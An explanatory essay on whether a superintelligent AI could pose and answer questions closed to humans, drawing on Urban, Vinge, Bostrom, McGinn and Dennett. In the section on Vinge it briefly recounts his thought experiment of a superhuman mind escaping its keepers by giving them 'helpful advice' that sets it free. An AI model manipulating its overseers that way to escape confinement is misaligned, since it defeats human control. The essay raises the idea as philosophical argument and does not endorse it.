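# Could an advanced AI answer questions that humans cannot yet ask? The argument from animal intelligence

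## What it means to be unable to ask a question

According to the argument from animal intelligence, a chimpanzee can see a skyscraper but cannot wonder who built it. An advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as far beyond humans in intelligence as humans are beyond chimpanzees might likewise ask and answer questions that humans cannot put into words. Whether this conclusion follows depends a good deal on what "cannot" means, because people fail to ask questions for several different reasons, and an AI that overcame one of these obstacles might not overcome another.

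### Four kinds of question

Ordinarily, an unanswered question is one that people can state but cannot yet answer. Until recently the standard example would have been the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out along the number line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking software Lean endorsed the proof the next day. However, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (Hindustan Times) adds that no outsider had yet reported confirming that the statement in the code is the real hypothesis.

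A safer example is the Collatz conjecture. Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one; then repeat. Starting from 5, the sequence runs 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on open problems, lists the full conjecture as open, with a partial result from September 2026 that some fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026), a newspaper column of 26 November, still counts it among the problems that are easy to state and hard to prove.

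An unasked question is one that nobody has posed, although existing concepts are enough to state it. One former example is how many pairs of points, among a given number on a flat sheet, can lie exactly one unit apart. Euclid had the concepts needed to ask this (points, distances and counting), but as far as the record shows, nobody asked it for some two thousand years. The conjecture about it dates from 1946, when the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős took the problem up, and it stood until OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026, as The Decoder recounts in *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Nobody can give a present-day example, because writing the question down would be asking it, but there is no doubt that such questions exist, since there are too many arbitrary questions of fact to ask them all. Raleigh, in *What can we know about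 unanswerable questions?*, remarks that there are also too many for anyone to answer, and gives the example of how many molecules make up his left thumbnail.

Aristotle, by contrast, could not have asked for the mass of the electron, however long he thought, because he had no concept of an electron. This is a question awaiting a concept, meaning one that nobody can state until someone forms a concept that other people could then learn. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher gives a similar case in *The Reach of Ignorance* (2009). Julius Caesar could not have known that his sword contained tungsten because the idea of tungsten did not yet exist, and Rescher is explicit that a lack of brain power was not the reason. If someone had taught Aristotle about electric charge and the difference between mass and weight, he could presumably have asked about the electron as well as any physics student today,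 who is born with much the same brain.

The final, disputed case is a question closed to humans, meaning one that no human could grasp even with teaching, time and tools. Most people will never follow the mathematics of quantum theory, but some do, so its questions are not closed. A question is also not closed just because nobody can imagine it now. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, notes that writers who called the universe stranger than we can imagine often seem to have meant only stranger than we can imagine at present, which is a remark about missing concepts. Nobody could read a question a billion pages long, but if each page makes sense to a human reader, it is far from clear that length alone puts the question beyond human understanding in any interesting way.

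### Why nobody can give an agreed example of a closed question

Suppose someone gives an example of a question that no human can understand. If that person understands the question, then a human has understood it and the example fails. If they don't, they have produced a string of words and have no way to show that the words express a question.

The difficulty has a better-known cousin concerning facts. Rescher points out that a person can know that there are facts she does not know, but cannot name one as a fact, since to know that it is a fact is already to know it. He calls a predicate of this sort (one that applies to something, though nobody can say to what) a "vagrant predicate". Logicians have a stricter version in the Church-Fitch theorem, which Raleigh takes as the model for his own arguments. Write Kp for "someone knows that p". The theorem states that nobody can know a conjunction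 of the form "p, and nobody knows that p":

¬◊K(p ∧ ¬Kp)

If someone knew the conjunction "p, and nobody knows that p", they would know each half, so they would know that p. But only truths can be known, so the second half would also be true, and nobody would know that p. This is a contradiction, so nobody can know the conjunction. The proof doesn't rule out knowing that some unknown truth exists.

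We can identify a fact we do not know by stating the question it would answer, such as whether the Collatz conjecture is true. We cannot do this with a closed question, because nobody can state it, so we can only indicate a topic. The philosopher Adam Morton, writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, admits the "obvious problem giving examples of the thoughts we do not have" and offers topics instead, such as how the activity of a brain can result in an experience with a particular feel, or how time can both flow and be a dimension of reality. He stops short of claiming that the words make sense. Someone who doubts that closed questions exist can reply that these are unanswered questions, muddled ones, or questions that require a concept we do not yet have, and nothing in Morton's list settles which.

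Adults can identify thoughts about death or the immensity of space that a five-year-old cannot yet have, and thoughts that a dog cannot have at all, because adults understand more than either. No human has the same advantage over humanity as a whole. We should therefore expect to have no agreed example of a question closed to humans, whether or not such questions exist, so the lack of one is not evidence for either side.

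Attempts to name something weaker, a question that people can state but will never answer, should also make us cautious. Raleigh retells Charles Peirce's story of Auguste Comte, who declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, shortly before astronomers began to learn it. *Unanswerable Questions*, published in *The Philosopher* in 1935, claimed that no human expedition would ever travel round the Moon to see its far side, though it allowed that only practical obstacles stood in the way. Apollo 8 carried people round the Moon in 1968. Rescher chooses his examples more carefully. He argues that a new traffic light saves lives, but that nobody can ever know whose. *Ignorance*, a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of the book containing this argument, objects that we may know some of the relevant what-ifs, such as that Sam would have been hit by a truck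 without the light, and that an all-knowing agent would know them all.

Rescher holds that nobody can identify a particular scientific question that will never be answered, because nobody can foresee the concepts of future science. He then proposes that one question science will never settle is whether any such questions exist. Raleigh points out that if we knew this question would never be answered, we would have an example of such a question, and so would have answered it. He concludes that the question may well go unanswered forever, but nobody can know that it will.

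### What a question presupposes

A missing concept matters because questions have presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, who define a question as presupposing a statement if and only if the truth of that statement is logically necessary for the question to have a true answer. "Who built it?" presupposes that someone built it. "What is the mass of the electron?" presupposes that electrons exist, have mass, and all have the same mass.

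A presupposition can be false. Nineteenth-century physicists asked how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the medium in which they thought light waves travelled. They understood the question, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley ran an experiment to answer it. The question had no true answer, because there is no ether. A person can also understand a presupposition and reject it. Aristotle knew of Democritus's atoms but did not believe in them, so he had no reason to ask how large an atom is, though he could have understood the question without any new concept.

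Aristotle could neither accept nor reject the presupposition that electrons have mass, because he had no concept of an electron. Asking a question also involves some grasp of what would count as an answer. According to the encyclopedia, most theorists would say that "Gerald Ford was the President of the USA in 1978" is a wrong answer to the question of who was President in 1978, while saying that "someone over three inches tall" was President is no answer at all. Every answer to the question about the electron, right or wrong, contains the concept of an electron, so Aristotle could not have grasped any of them. Even if someone had taught him to pronounce the question, he would not have been asking it.

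Sometimes people can ask a question but lack a concept they need to answer it. The Collatz question can be understood with school arithmetic, but solving it may require ideas that nobody has had yet. That is one way to read Erdős's comment, quoted by Evans, that "mathematics may not be ready for such problems."

The presuppositions of a question come from what people already know or believe, so the questions people can ask change with their knowledge. Rescher concludes in *Question Dynamics* that people in one era may answer a question that people in another could not have posed.

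### Originating a question and following it

To originate a question is to be the first to pose it, and to follow a question is to understand it once someone else has explained it. People often follow questions they did not originate. Erdős's question about points on a sheet takes only a minute to follow, though geometers worked for two thousand years without posing it. Almost everyone who has asked about the mass of the electron was following the question, using a concept that other people formed. So the fact that humans have not originated a question, or could not originate it now, is rather weak evidence that they could not follow it.

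| Kind of question | Example | Could people of the time originate it? | Could they follow it, once explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered | Does every Collatz sequence reach 1? | Someone already has | Yes |
| Unasked | Points one unit apart, before Erdős | Yes, but nobody did | Yes |
| Awaiting a concept | The mass of the electron, in Aristotle's day | Only after forming the concept | Yes, with teaching |
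| Closed to humans | None agreed | No | No |

People can also understand a question without understanding its answer. Mathematicians have understood the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, but according to Hindustan Times, Alpöge concedes that he is not yet expert in the parts of the proof that Claude worked out.

A person who cannot follow someone else's thinking may still know that the other person is thinking something. Morton says this is his own attitude to some mathematicians and economists. He adds that such recognition can pass along a chain. A child trusts an adult, the adult trusts a genius, and the genius can tell that an apparently mad person is making sense. In the same way, people might come to believe an AI that said it had asked a question they could not ask, though how far they should trust it is a separate issue.

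### Four claims in one sentence

"Could an AI answer questions that humans cannot formulate?" combines four questions that need very different amounts of evidence.

The weakest claim is that an AI could answer questions that people have asked but failed to answer. The counterexample of May 2026 already confirms this. But it is not literally a case of an AI answering a question that humans cannot yet ask, because people had formulated the question eighty years earlier.

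A somewhat stronger claim is that an AI could ask and answer questions that people could have asked but did not. This claim is interesting only if the questions are worth asking, because even a short program can ask and answer new ones. For example, it can pick a forty-digit number at random and count the steps it takes to reach 1 under the Collatz rule. Almost certainly nobody has ever asked about that number.

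A still stronger claim is that an AI could form a concept that no human has, then use it to state and answer a question. People could then learn the concept and understand the question and its answer. Later physicists could have done the same for Aristotle. In this case, people cannot formulate the question today, but they could once they had learned the concept.

The strongest claim is that an AI could ask and answer questions that no human could ever grasp. Unlike the others, it is partly a claim about humans. If humans could grasp every question, the claim is false of every possible machine, however capable. An AI that solved a series of conjectures would not show that some questions are beyond human grasp.

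Success at answering questions might still be some evidence of an ability to ask them. Morton defines answering power as the ability to find ways out of problems and asking power as the ability to distinguish possibilities, and he conjectures that a general increase in one tends to bring an increase in the other. If he is right, the record of AI systems on old problems gives some support to the claims about unasked questions and new concepts. But it would not show whether people could follow the questions that a more capable mind went on to ask.

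Three views dominate the argument. The first is that a sufficiently better mind would ask questions that humans cannot, much as humans ask questions that chimpanzees cannot. The second is that some questions are permanently beyond humans, because the human mind has limits that no teaching or technology would remove. The third is that humans can understand anything that can be explained, so the most that can keep them from asking a question is a concept they do not yet have.

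## The view that a better mind would ask questions we cannot

The chimpanzee and the skyscraper come from a 2015 post by Tim Urban on his blog Wait But Why. Urban argues that a very intelligent computer's larger advantage would lie in its abilities rather than its speed. He writes that people often picture such a computer as a human-like mind running a million times faster, which could work out in five minutes what would take a person a decade. Human brains, however, can handle complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning, and he thinks a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster would still lack these abilities. Even with a decade to spend, Urban says, it could not work out how to assemble an intricate model with a set of custom tools, which a person could do in a few hours.

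Urban uses the skyscraper to move from tasks to questions. He says a chimpanzee can become familiar with people and with skyscrapers but will never understand that people built the skyscraper, because it takes anything that large to be part of nature. If it never occurs to the chimpanzee that anyone built the skyscraper, it will not ask who did. Urban states this without describing any experiment on apes.

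He then imagines a machine as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees, and concludes that people could never comprehend what it can do, "even if the machine tried to explain it to us". This is a much stronger claim than that the machine would think of things first. Urban's chimpanzee can neither think of the question about the skyscraper nor understand it, and he expects humans to fail at both with the machine's questions. He was more cautious in a talk at the Wharton business school, where, according to Knowledge at Wharton, he said only that we "might not" be able to understand what such a system had done.

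The idea is at least two decades older than the skyscraper. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could keep superhuman machines safely confined. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asks the reader to imagine being the prisoner of masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He calls a fast mind of this human kind "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than a faster clock, and to show the difference he asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of doggy living, would arrive at any human insight. He clearly expects the answer to be no. (At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in about nine hours.)

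Vinge adds that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind first. So he thinks the limit lies in how the mind works, which running it faster wouldn't change. But a new ability can also look like greater speed. Earlier in the essay, Vinge writes that animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas humans can run through "what if" cases in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. On his account, this speed comes from an ability that other animals mostly lack.

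### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the same contrast more carefully in chapter 3 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a detailed computer copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

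A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general areas. Bostrom imagines a planet with today's communications technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking. The argument from animal intelligence needs this form of superintelligence, which is also the hardest to describe precisely because nobody has met a mind that is better than the best human minds in this way. Bostrom therefore looks to other animals for evidence and considers whether something other than quality of thinking explains how they differ from humans. Computing power probably doesn't, because elephants and whales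 may well have more of it than humans. Living in a large, organised society doesn't either, because ants do that, and people in small, isolated hunter-gatherer bands have highly developed human abilities without it. Teaching doesn't explain the difference, because chimpanzees and dolphins still fall far short of humans after intensive training. Bostrom concludes that human achievements depend significantly on inherited features of the brain that other animals lack.

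Bostrom's second body of evidence comes from people who lack one particular ability. People with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise simple tunes, yet they are normal in most other respects. An ear for tunes evidently requires special circuitry that general intelligence does not supply. There may therefore be talents that no human has but that a machine could have with no more computing power than a human brain. Bostrom writes that humans would become superintelligent if they gained a new set of abilities that helped them as much as language did.

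Amusia shows that a mind can be good in general and still lack a specific ability, but it is weaker evidence that such a mind would be unable to ask certain questions. Someone with amusia can ask who wrote a song, and can learn that a melody is a series of pitches with certain ratios between them. If everyone had amusia, perhaps nobody would ever have asked why some tunes are easier to remember than others, but a visitor who could hear tunes might explain the question to them. They would need a new concept to ask the question, but nothing about amusia suggests that they could never ask it.

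### What a mind can do itself and what it can build

Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do with its own abilities, from its indirect reach, which is what it could achieve by first building another kind of mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, summarizes his argument that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so all three have the same indirect reach. Bostrom says present-day humans share that indirect reach, provided they eventually create some form of superintelligence.

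Direct reach is harder to compare. A speed superintelligence would do best at tasks that require a long sequence of steps, and a collective one at tasks that can be divided up or that benefit from many perspectives. Bostrom thinks quality superintelligence would be the most capable "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that are, for all practical purposes, beyond the other two. He expects the parts of these problems to depend on one another so heavily that nobody can solve and check them one at a time. The problems might also require new ways of representing a subject that are "too deep or too complicated for the current edition of mortals" to discover or use effectively.

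The qualifier "for all practical purposes" is needed because, in principle, a person with enough paper and time could carry out by hand each step of any computer program, including one that ran a quality superintelligence. This might take longer than the age of the universe, and the person could write down the correct answer without knowing what question it answered. Similarly, if people build a machine that solves a problem no human can grasp, the problem was within their indirect reach, even though no human has understood it.

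Even so, humans could reach such questions indirectly in a way that chimpanzees could not. No chimpanzee could build a human or ask one for a better brain. People might use a superintelligent machine to improve their own minds, much as Vinge's dog might benefit from rewiring. Bostrom's phrase about the "current edition" of mortals allows for this. Their descendants could then ask questions that no one alive today can ask.

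### The argument in steps

The authors above don't set out the analogy as a formal argument, but it can run like this:

1. Humans can ask questions that chimpanzees cannot, and extra thinking time would not enable chimpanzees to ask them.
2. The reason is that human minds have abilities that chimpanzee minds lack.
3. There could be minds with abilities that human minds lack, and these could matter as much as the ones that separate humans from chimpanzees.
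4. An AI could have a mind of this kind.
5. Such an AI would ask questions that humans could not originate.
6. Explanation would help humans with these questions no more than it helps a chimpanzee with the skyscraper.

Conclusion: an AI could ask questions that no human could ever grasp, and answer at least some of them.

The first two premises, about chimpanzees, imply that a question can be closed to one kind of mind and open to another, but not that any question is closed to humans. Premises 3 and 4, that better minds are possible and that an AI could have one, support the modest claims about unanswered and unasked questions, since a better mind should solve some old problems and notice some that people overlooked. Premise 5 extends the argument to questions that require a concept humans do not yet have. Only premise 6, about explanation, extends it to questions closed to humans.

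Much of this would follow from speed alone. About 2,200 years separate Aristotle from the discovery of the electron in 1897. Minds like ours running a million times faster would live through that span in less than a day. Physicists also needed vacuum tubes and batteries, but if thinking were enough, these faster minds could form a great many concepts that nobody has yet. So a person can doubt that quality superintelligence is possible and still expect an AI to ask questions that people cannot yet put into words. Only the claim about closed questions requires quality superintelligence, and that claim also requires the premise about explanation.

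Urban asserts that premise outright. Bostrom writes only of frameworks that people could not discover or could not use effectively. People might still understand such frameworks, just as many students understand a proof that they could never have found and could not extend.

Bostrom's account, however, suggests a better defence of the premise than Urban gives. Explanation usually works by breaking a subject into pieces that the learner can take in one at a time. If some problems cannot be divided this way, and understanding them requires holding more in mind at once than a human brain can manage, then patience and good teaching may not help. The obvious reply is that a chimpanzee has no language in which to follow an explanation of a skyscraper, whereas humans have language and can also write things down. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and holds that humans can understand anything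 that can be explained. At the very least, the chimpanzee's failure is poor evidence about what happens to a listener who can ask the teacher to repeat a step.

### Only one large gap

Replacing the chimpanzee with a dog, an elephant, a dolphin or an ant does not give the argument a second case, because humans are the more intelligent species in every comparison. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a blog post whose author calls it "underinformed musings", raises this objection to the related argument that smarter machines would dominate humans as humans dominate chimpanzees. The author looks for other pairs of animals to get beyond "a sample size of 1". Chimpanzees live alongside leopards but do not dominate them, and leopards fairly often kill chimpanzees. The author suspects that a single divide separates humans from all other animals. There might be another between humans and AI,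 but the author sees no reason to be, say, 90% confident of it.

The same objection applies to questions. If each increase in intelligence made new questions possible, a chimpanzee should be able to ask something that a leopard cannot. Urban, Vinge and Bostrom give no example of such a question.

Whether a second divide is likely depends on what produced the first. Several commenters on the post think it was accumulated knowledge. One argues that an individual human is no more intelligent than a chimpanzee, but that humans imitate one another reliably enough to keep what earlier generations learned and add to it. On this view, a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, so an AI could only do what humans already do, but faster. *How Smart Are Humans?* similarly suggests that language would probably give humans a very large advantage even if they were otherwise no more intelligent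 than other primates.

Bostrom's trained chimpanzees give the defenders some support. Human teachers offered them a good deal of human culture and they could take in only a little of it, so there must be some difference in the animals themselves. That difference could still be one that occurs only once, such as the capacity for language. A story from Urban's Wharton talk also supports them. Urban imagines someone from before the invention of farming arriving in 1750 and seeing cities and towering churches, and he thinks the shock might kill the visitor. The visitor would presumably be shocked because he could tell that people had made these things. He knows no more about masonry than a chimpanzee does, so knowledge of building is not what separates them. But the story is imaginary, and the visitor has a language and a human upbringing as well as a human brain, so it can't show that the brain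 alone makes the difference.

Other commenters reply that an AI could escape limits that hold for every human. Training a human expert from scratch takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. It need not age and could be an expert in every field at once. Most of these are advantages of speed or numbers, which are reasons to expect more answers and more unasked questions, and perhaps new concepts sooner. Breadth may be different, because a single mind that knew all of chemistry, law and number theory might form concepts that no specialist would think of, though someone could still explain them to the specialists afterwards.

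A single case is weak evidence that a better AI would ask questions closed to humans, but stronger evidence that one could. If the chimpanzee really is cut off from the question about the skyscraper, then a mind can be quite good at other things and still be cut off from some questions. Anyone who thinks this cannot happen to humans needs to explain why humans are the exception. Deutsch has an explanation, and if it is right, the argument fails at the premise about explanation, however many cases there are.

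### Whether intelligence is a single ladder

Saying that a machine is as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees requires ranking minds in a single order and comparing the distances between them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that nobody can do this in a principled way. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are vastly many possible goals and environments, and a mind can be good with some and hopeless with others. To get a single score, someone has to decide how much each kind of success should count. In their example, if one reasonable scheme gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different number.

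They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, that combines real insight with mistakes few people would make. They share the philosopher Susan Schneider's view, which they take from her, that AI will not climb steadily from below the human level to above it. On this view, excellent results on one kind of task tell us little about a system's abilities elsewhere, so proving hard theorems does not move an AI up a scale that includes chimpanzees and humans.

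A defender of the analogy can give up the ladder without giving up the conclusion. Write Q(M) for the set of questions that a mind M can follow. On a single ladder, for any two minds A and B, one of these sets must contain the other:

Q(A) ⊆ Q(B) or Q(B) ⊆ Q(A)

The conclusion requires much less, namely that for some possible AI

Q(AI) ⊄ Q(human)

which means only that the AI could follow at least one question that humans could not. Humans might also follow some that the AI could not. Bostrom, for his part, notes that bats are better than people at interpreting sonar, and allows that the direct reaches of his three forms may have no definite order. But he also writes of machines reaching "parity" with humans and then passing them, and it is this way of talking that Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticise.

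AI's strangeness might even help the argument. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, but an image-recognition program mislabels it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the program is responding consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this explanation to the one critics often give, that the error proves the program understands nothing. A machine that sorts the world by features invisible to us might come to ask questions that would never occur to us.

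People can understand these features, however, since Ilyas and his colleagues discovered them and wrote a paper about them. People, unlike bats, have also asked how bat sonar works and largely found out, even though they cannot do what bats do with it. Differences in ability between two minds may well affect which questions each thinks to ask, but it is much less clear that they limit which questions each can understand.

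### How high the steps are

Urban draws intelligence as a staircase, with animals on the lower steps, humans higher up and many more steps above them. He puts a machine two steps above humans and asserts that its lead over us would be as great as our lead over chimpanzees. Compared with a machine near the top, we would be like ants. He does not say what a step measures. In the Wharton talk he mentions how little DNA separates humans from chimpanzees, but this measures genetic difference, and a small genetic change can have either a small or an enormous effect on a mind.

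Putting numbers on the steps of Urban's staircase doesn't help show who could understand whom. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), in explaining how quickly AI might pass the human level, uses an invented scale on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, average humans 100 and Einstein 200, and warns in capital letters that IQ does not actually work this way. On this scale the average human is 70 points above a chimpanzee and 100 points below Einstein. If distance decided who could understand whom, most of us would be less able to understand Einstein than a chimpanzee is to understand us. Yet most people can understand one of the questions he started from, which was what he would see if he travelled alongside a beam of light. The FAQ's scale was never meant to settle who can understand whom, and Urban's staircase, which is the same sort of scale without the numbers, can't settle it either. *Critique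 of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related complaint that Bostrom's book about superintelligence says too little about what intelligence is.

Defenders can reply that the exact height of the steps doesn't matter as long as there are some above us, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at the best mind possible. According to the reading-group guide, Bostrom thinks machines could go further because electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can signal to one another about two million times faster, and because no skull limits how many of them a machine can have. These are advantages of speed and size, and Vinge used his example of the dog to warn against expecting too much from speed.

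The guide also suggests that machines could have dedicated abilities in areas where people have to rely on slow general reasoning, which is better evidence for a difference in quality. Human vision is a dedicated ability that lets us see that a chair is behind a table without working it out. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, likewise says that better architectures and learning algorithms may be even more important than processing power, though they are harder to predict.

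A machine that could perceive a ten-dimensional shape the way we perceive a room would probably ask questions about such shapes that have never occurred to a mathematician. But mathematicians already use coordinates and algebra to work with ten-dimensional shapes they cannot picture. They would be slower than the machine and would miss a great deal, but they might still be able to follow its questions once it had written them out.

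## The view that some questions are closed to humans for good

Mathematicians can follow questions about ten-dimensional shapes, even though human senses do not equip anyone to ask them. Some philosophers think there is still a limit to what people can understand, and their argument does not depend on how much more capable than humans a machine might become. They reason that the human mind is a biological organ and that every organ can do some things and not others, so there are probably truths people will never grasp, however long they work at them. The philosopher Owen Flanagan nicknamed these writers the "new mysterians", after the rock group Question Mark and the Mysterians.

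### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which will always elude them. In an essay in Inference, he gives the free, creative use of language as an example of a mystery. Linguists have made considerable progress on the inner system that lets a person form sentences, but not on how the person chooses what to say. He quotes two neuroscientists, Emilio Bizzi and Robert Ajemian, who say much the same about raising an arm. Researchers have some idea how the body carries out the movement, but little insight into what directs it. The same could be true of a problem that humans haven't solved yet, so these examples don't show that any question is closed to humans for good.

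Chomsky expects mysteries because, he argues, a mind with no built-in structure would learn nothing. Children master a language within a few years from patchy evidence, and he explains this by an inborn capacity that steers them towards certain kinds of grammar. The same capacity should make other kinds of grammar hard or impossible to learn. He thinks a "science-forming faculty" does something similar for theories. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), he regards the existence of human cognitive limits as a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology.

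But a definite structure doesn't always impose this kind of limit. Boudry and colleagues compare an adding machine with a digital computer. Both have a definite structure, but the adding machine can do very little, while the computer can carry out any computation that doesn't require infinite resources. Other animals may be like the adding machine and humans like the computer. Chomsky's truism is only that the human mind must have some structure, so it is compatible with this possibility.

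The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) uses "epistemic boundedness" to mean that our inborn makeup limits the kinds of problems we can solve, and hence the kinds of things we can know. He thinks every finite mind is bounded in this way and, as Boudry and colleagues report, dismisses the idea of an unbounded one as "just incoherent". If he is right, some questions would be closed to an AI too, and these might include every question that is closed to us.

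Fodor discusses minds bounded by a shortage of concepts. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds limits of syntax, abduction (coming up with hypotheses) and implementation. The last two need not close a question. Someone who would never have come up with a hypothesis may follow it easily once another person explains it, and writing things down can make up for a short memory.

Critics of Fodor also point out that people acquire concepts by deferring to experts. Someone who has never studied physics can wonder whether electrons wear out, and rely on physicists to settle what "electron" means. If this counts as having the concept, people could acquire many concepts from an AI in the same way, though they might understand them no better than this person understands electrons.

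### McGinn's argument about consciousness

The best-known attempt to identify a particular mystery is Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). It defines cognitive closure: a type of mind is closed to a property if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real.

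McGinn's own example is how a brain produces conscious experience. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, since the alternative would be a miracle, and he calls this property P. People could look for P through introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection shows them their experience but not how it depends on the brain. Studying the brain relies on the senses, which present things laid out in space, and McGinn cannot imagine any spatial feature of a brain, however exotic, that would make clear why its owner experiences yellow.

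Scientists often infer things they cannot perceive, so he must also argue that we cannot infer the property that explains consciousness. He suggests that we form concepts of unobservable things by extending what we observe, as when we think of a molecule as a very small version of a familiar kind of object. We will need only more physical properties to explain physical observations of the brain. Consciousness is not among those observations, so we can never infer the property that explains it from them.

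McGinn also uses the example of bats. A complete theory of how brains produce experience would explain what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. To understand the theory, we would have to understand that experience, and he thinks people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves. So even if we could explain how our own brains produce experience, we could not explain how bats' brains do.

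The step about forming concepts is doubtful. Physicists did not arrive at the quantum state, the mathematical object they use to describe an atom, by imagining a smaller version of something visible. Researchers can also go beyond studying the brain alone by asking people what they are experiencing and comparing the answers with brain activity, which makes consciousness one of the things they have to explain. McGinn holds that ideas drawn from the brain can never explain experience, or the reverse, so he would probably say that such comparisons show which experiences go with which brain states but not why. That may be true of the comparisons made so far. But to show that it will be true of every future theory, he mostly asks readers to imagine a property that would remove the mystery and predicts that they will fail.

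Even if McGinn's argument works, it does not give an example of a closed question, because anyone can understand the question of how brains produce experience. He argues only that the answer is out of reach. But his conclusion implies that closed questions exist. If no human can form the concept of P, people can still ask a few questions that refer to it indirectly, such as whether an octopus has whatever makes a brain conscious, but they cannot ask any that require knowing what P is. Similarly, the ancient Greeks could ask why rubbed amber attracts straw but could not ask about the charge of an electron. The Greeks, however, could have been taught the concepts they lacked.

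The argument also gives little support to the idea that a more intelligent AI would succeed where we fail. McGinn writes that our descendants will not solve the problem, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their concepts through perception and introspection. A mind that could solve it would have to reason about brains and experiences without relying on perception or introspection, somewhat as we think about numbers. He "would not be surprised" if no possible mind could solve it. On his view, an AI would need to be a different kind of mind, and a system that learned its concepts from human writing and photographs might well have the same limitation.

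By 2000 McGinn was calling the bond between mind and brain "an ultimate mystery" (quoted in Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*). Boudry and colleagues object that to be so sure, he would need to know what consciousness is like, how the human mind works and why the two don't fit, yet he holds that the nature of consciousness is hidden from us. In a 1993 book he had proposed that they don't fit because people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, and consciousness cannot be understood this way. This is close to Bostrom's suggestion about problems that nobody can divide into pieces. Boudry and colleagues reply that McGinn's proposal is speculative and has little to do with current research on how people think.

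### Why the monkey is not baffled

Dennett (1991) argued in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, that the comparison with monkeys fails. A monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, so it is not puzzled by them. Dennett writes, "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." People are baffled by consciousness because they do understand the question, so in his view the monkey is no precedent for the human case. He asks for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

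Dennett wants an example of a creature that can appreciate a problem but can never formulate its solution. McGinn had described one, but he had to invent it. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, thought that all our ideas are copies of what we have sensed or felt. A creature whose mind really worked like that might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so physics would puzzle it permanently. McGinn adds that children can often appreciate a problem whose solution they cannot yet formulate, but most children grow out of this, so they are not the example Dennett wants.

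Dennett also uses Chomsky and Fodor's own work to argue against them. Both have said that people can parse an endless variety of sentences, and so presumably understand them. If we can understand all the sentences, he asks, why not the ones that state the solution to the problem of consciousness? This argument is less convincing, because parsing a sentence does not supply a missing concept. Aristotle could have parsed the Greek for "the electron has a mass" without understanding it.

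The point about the monkey weakens McGinn's example more than it weakens the general view. If being baffled by a question is a sign that we understand it, then questions that are closed to us will never baffle us, just as electrons never baffle the monkey. Dennett does not deny that some phenomena might always be beyond human understanding, but he objects to declaring consciousness one of them without first looking at the concepts cognitive science has developed, such as the description of a mind as software running on a brain.

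### What tools and metaphors can do

Dennett also observes that an unaided brain probably cannot grasp even long division. We manage it with pencil and paper. So when someone says that a question is beyond the human mind, we need to know whether they mean a brain by itself or a brain with books, instruments, computers and colleagues.

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry develop this into a general answer to the mysterians in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They distinguish having a true theory from grasping it intuitively, and accuse McGinn of concluding that a true theory is impossible because an intuitive grasp is difficult. McGinn writes that the head "spins" when we think about mind and brain, but quantum mechanics has the same effect, and physicists still use it to make extremely accurate predictions.

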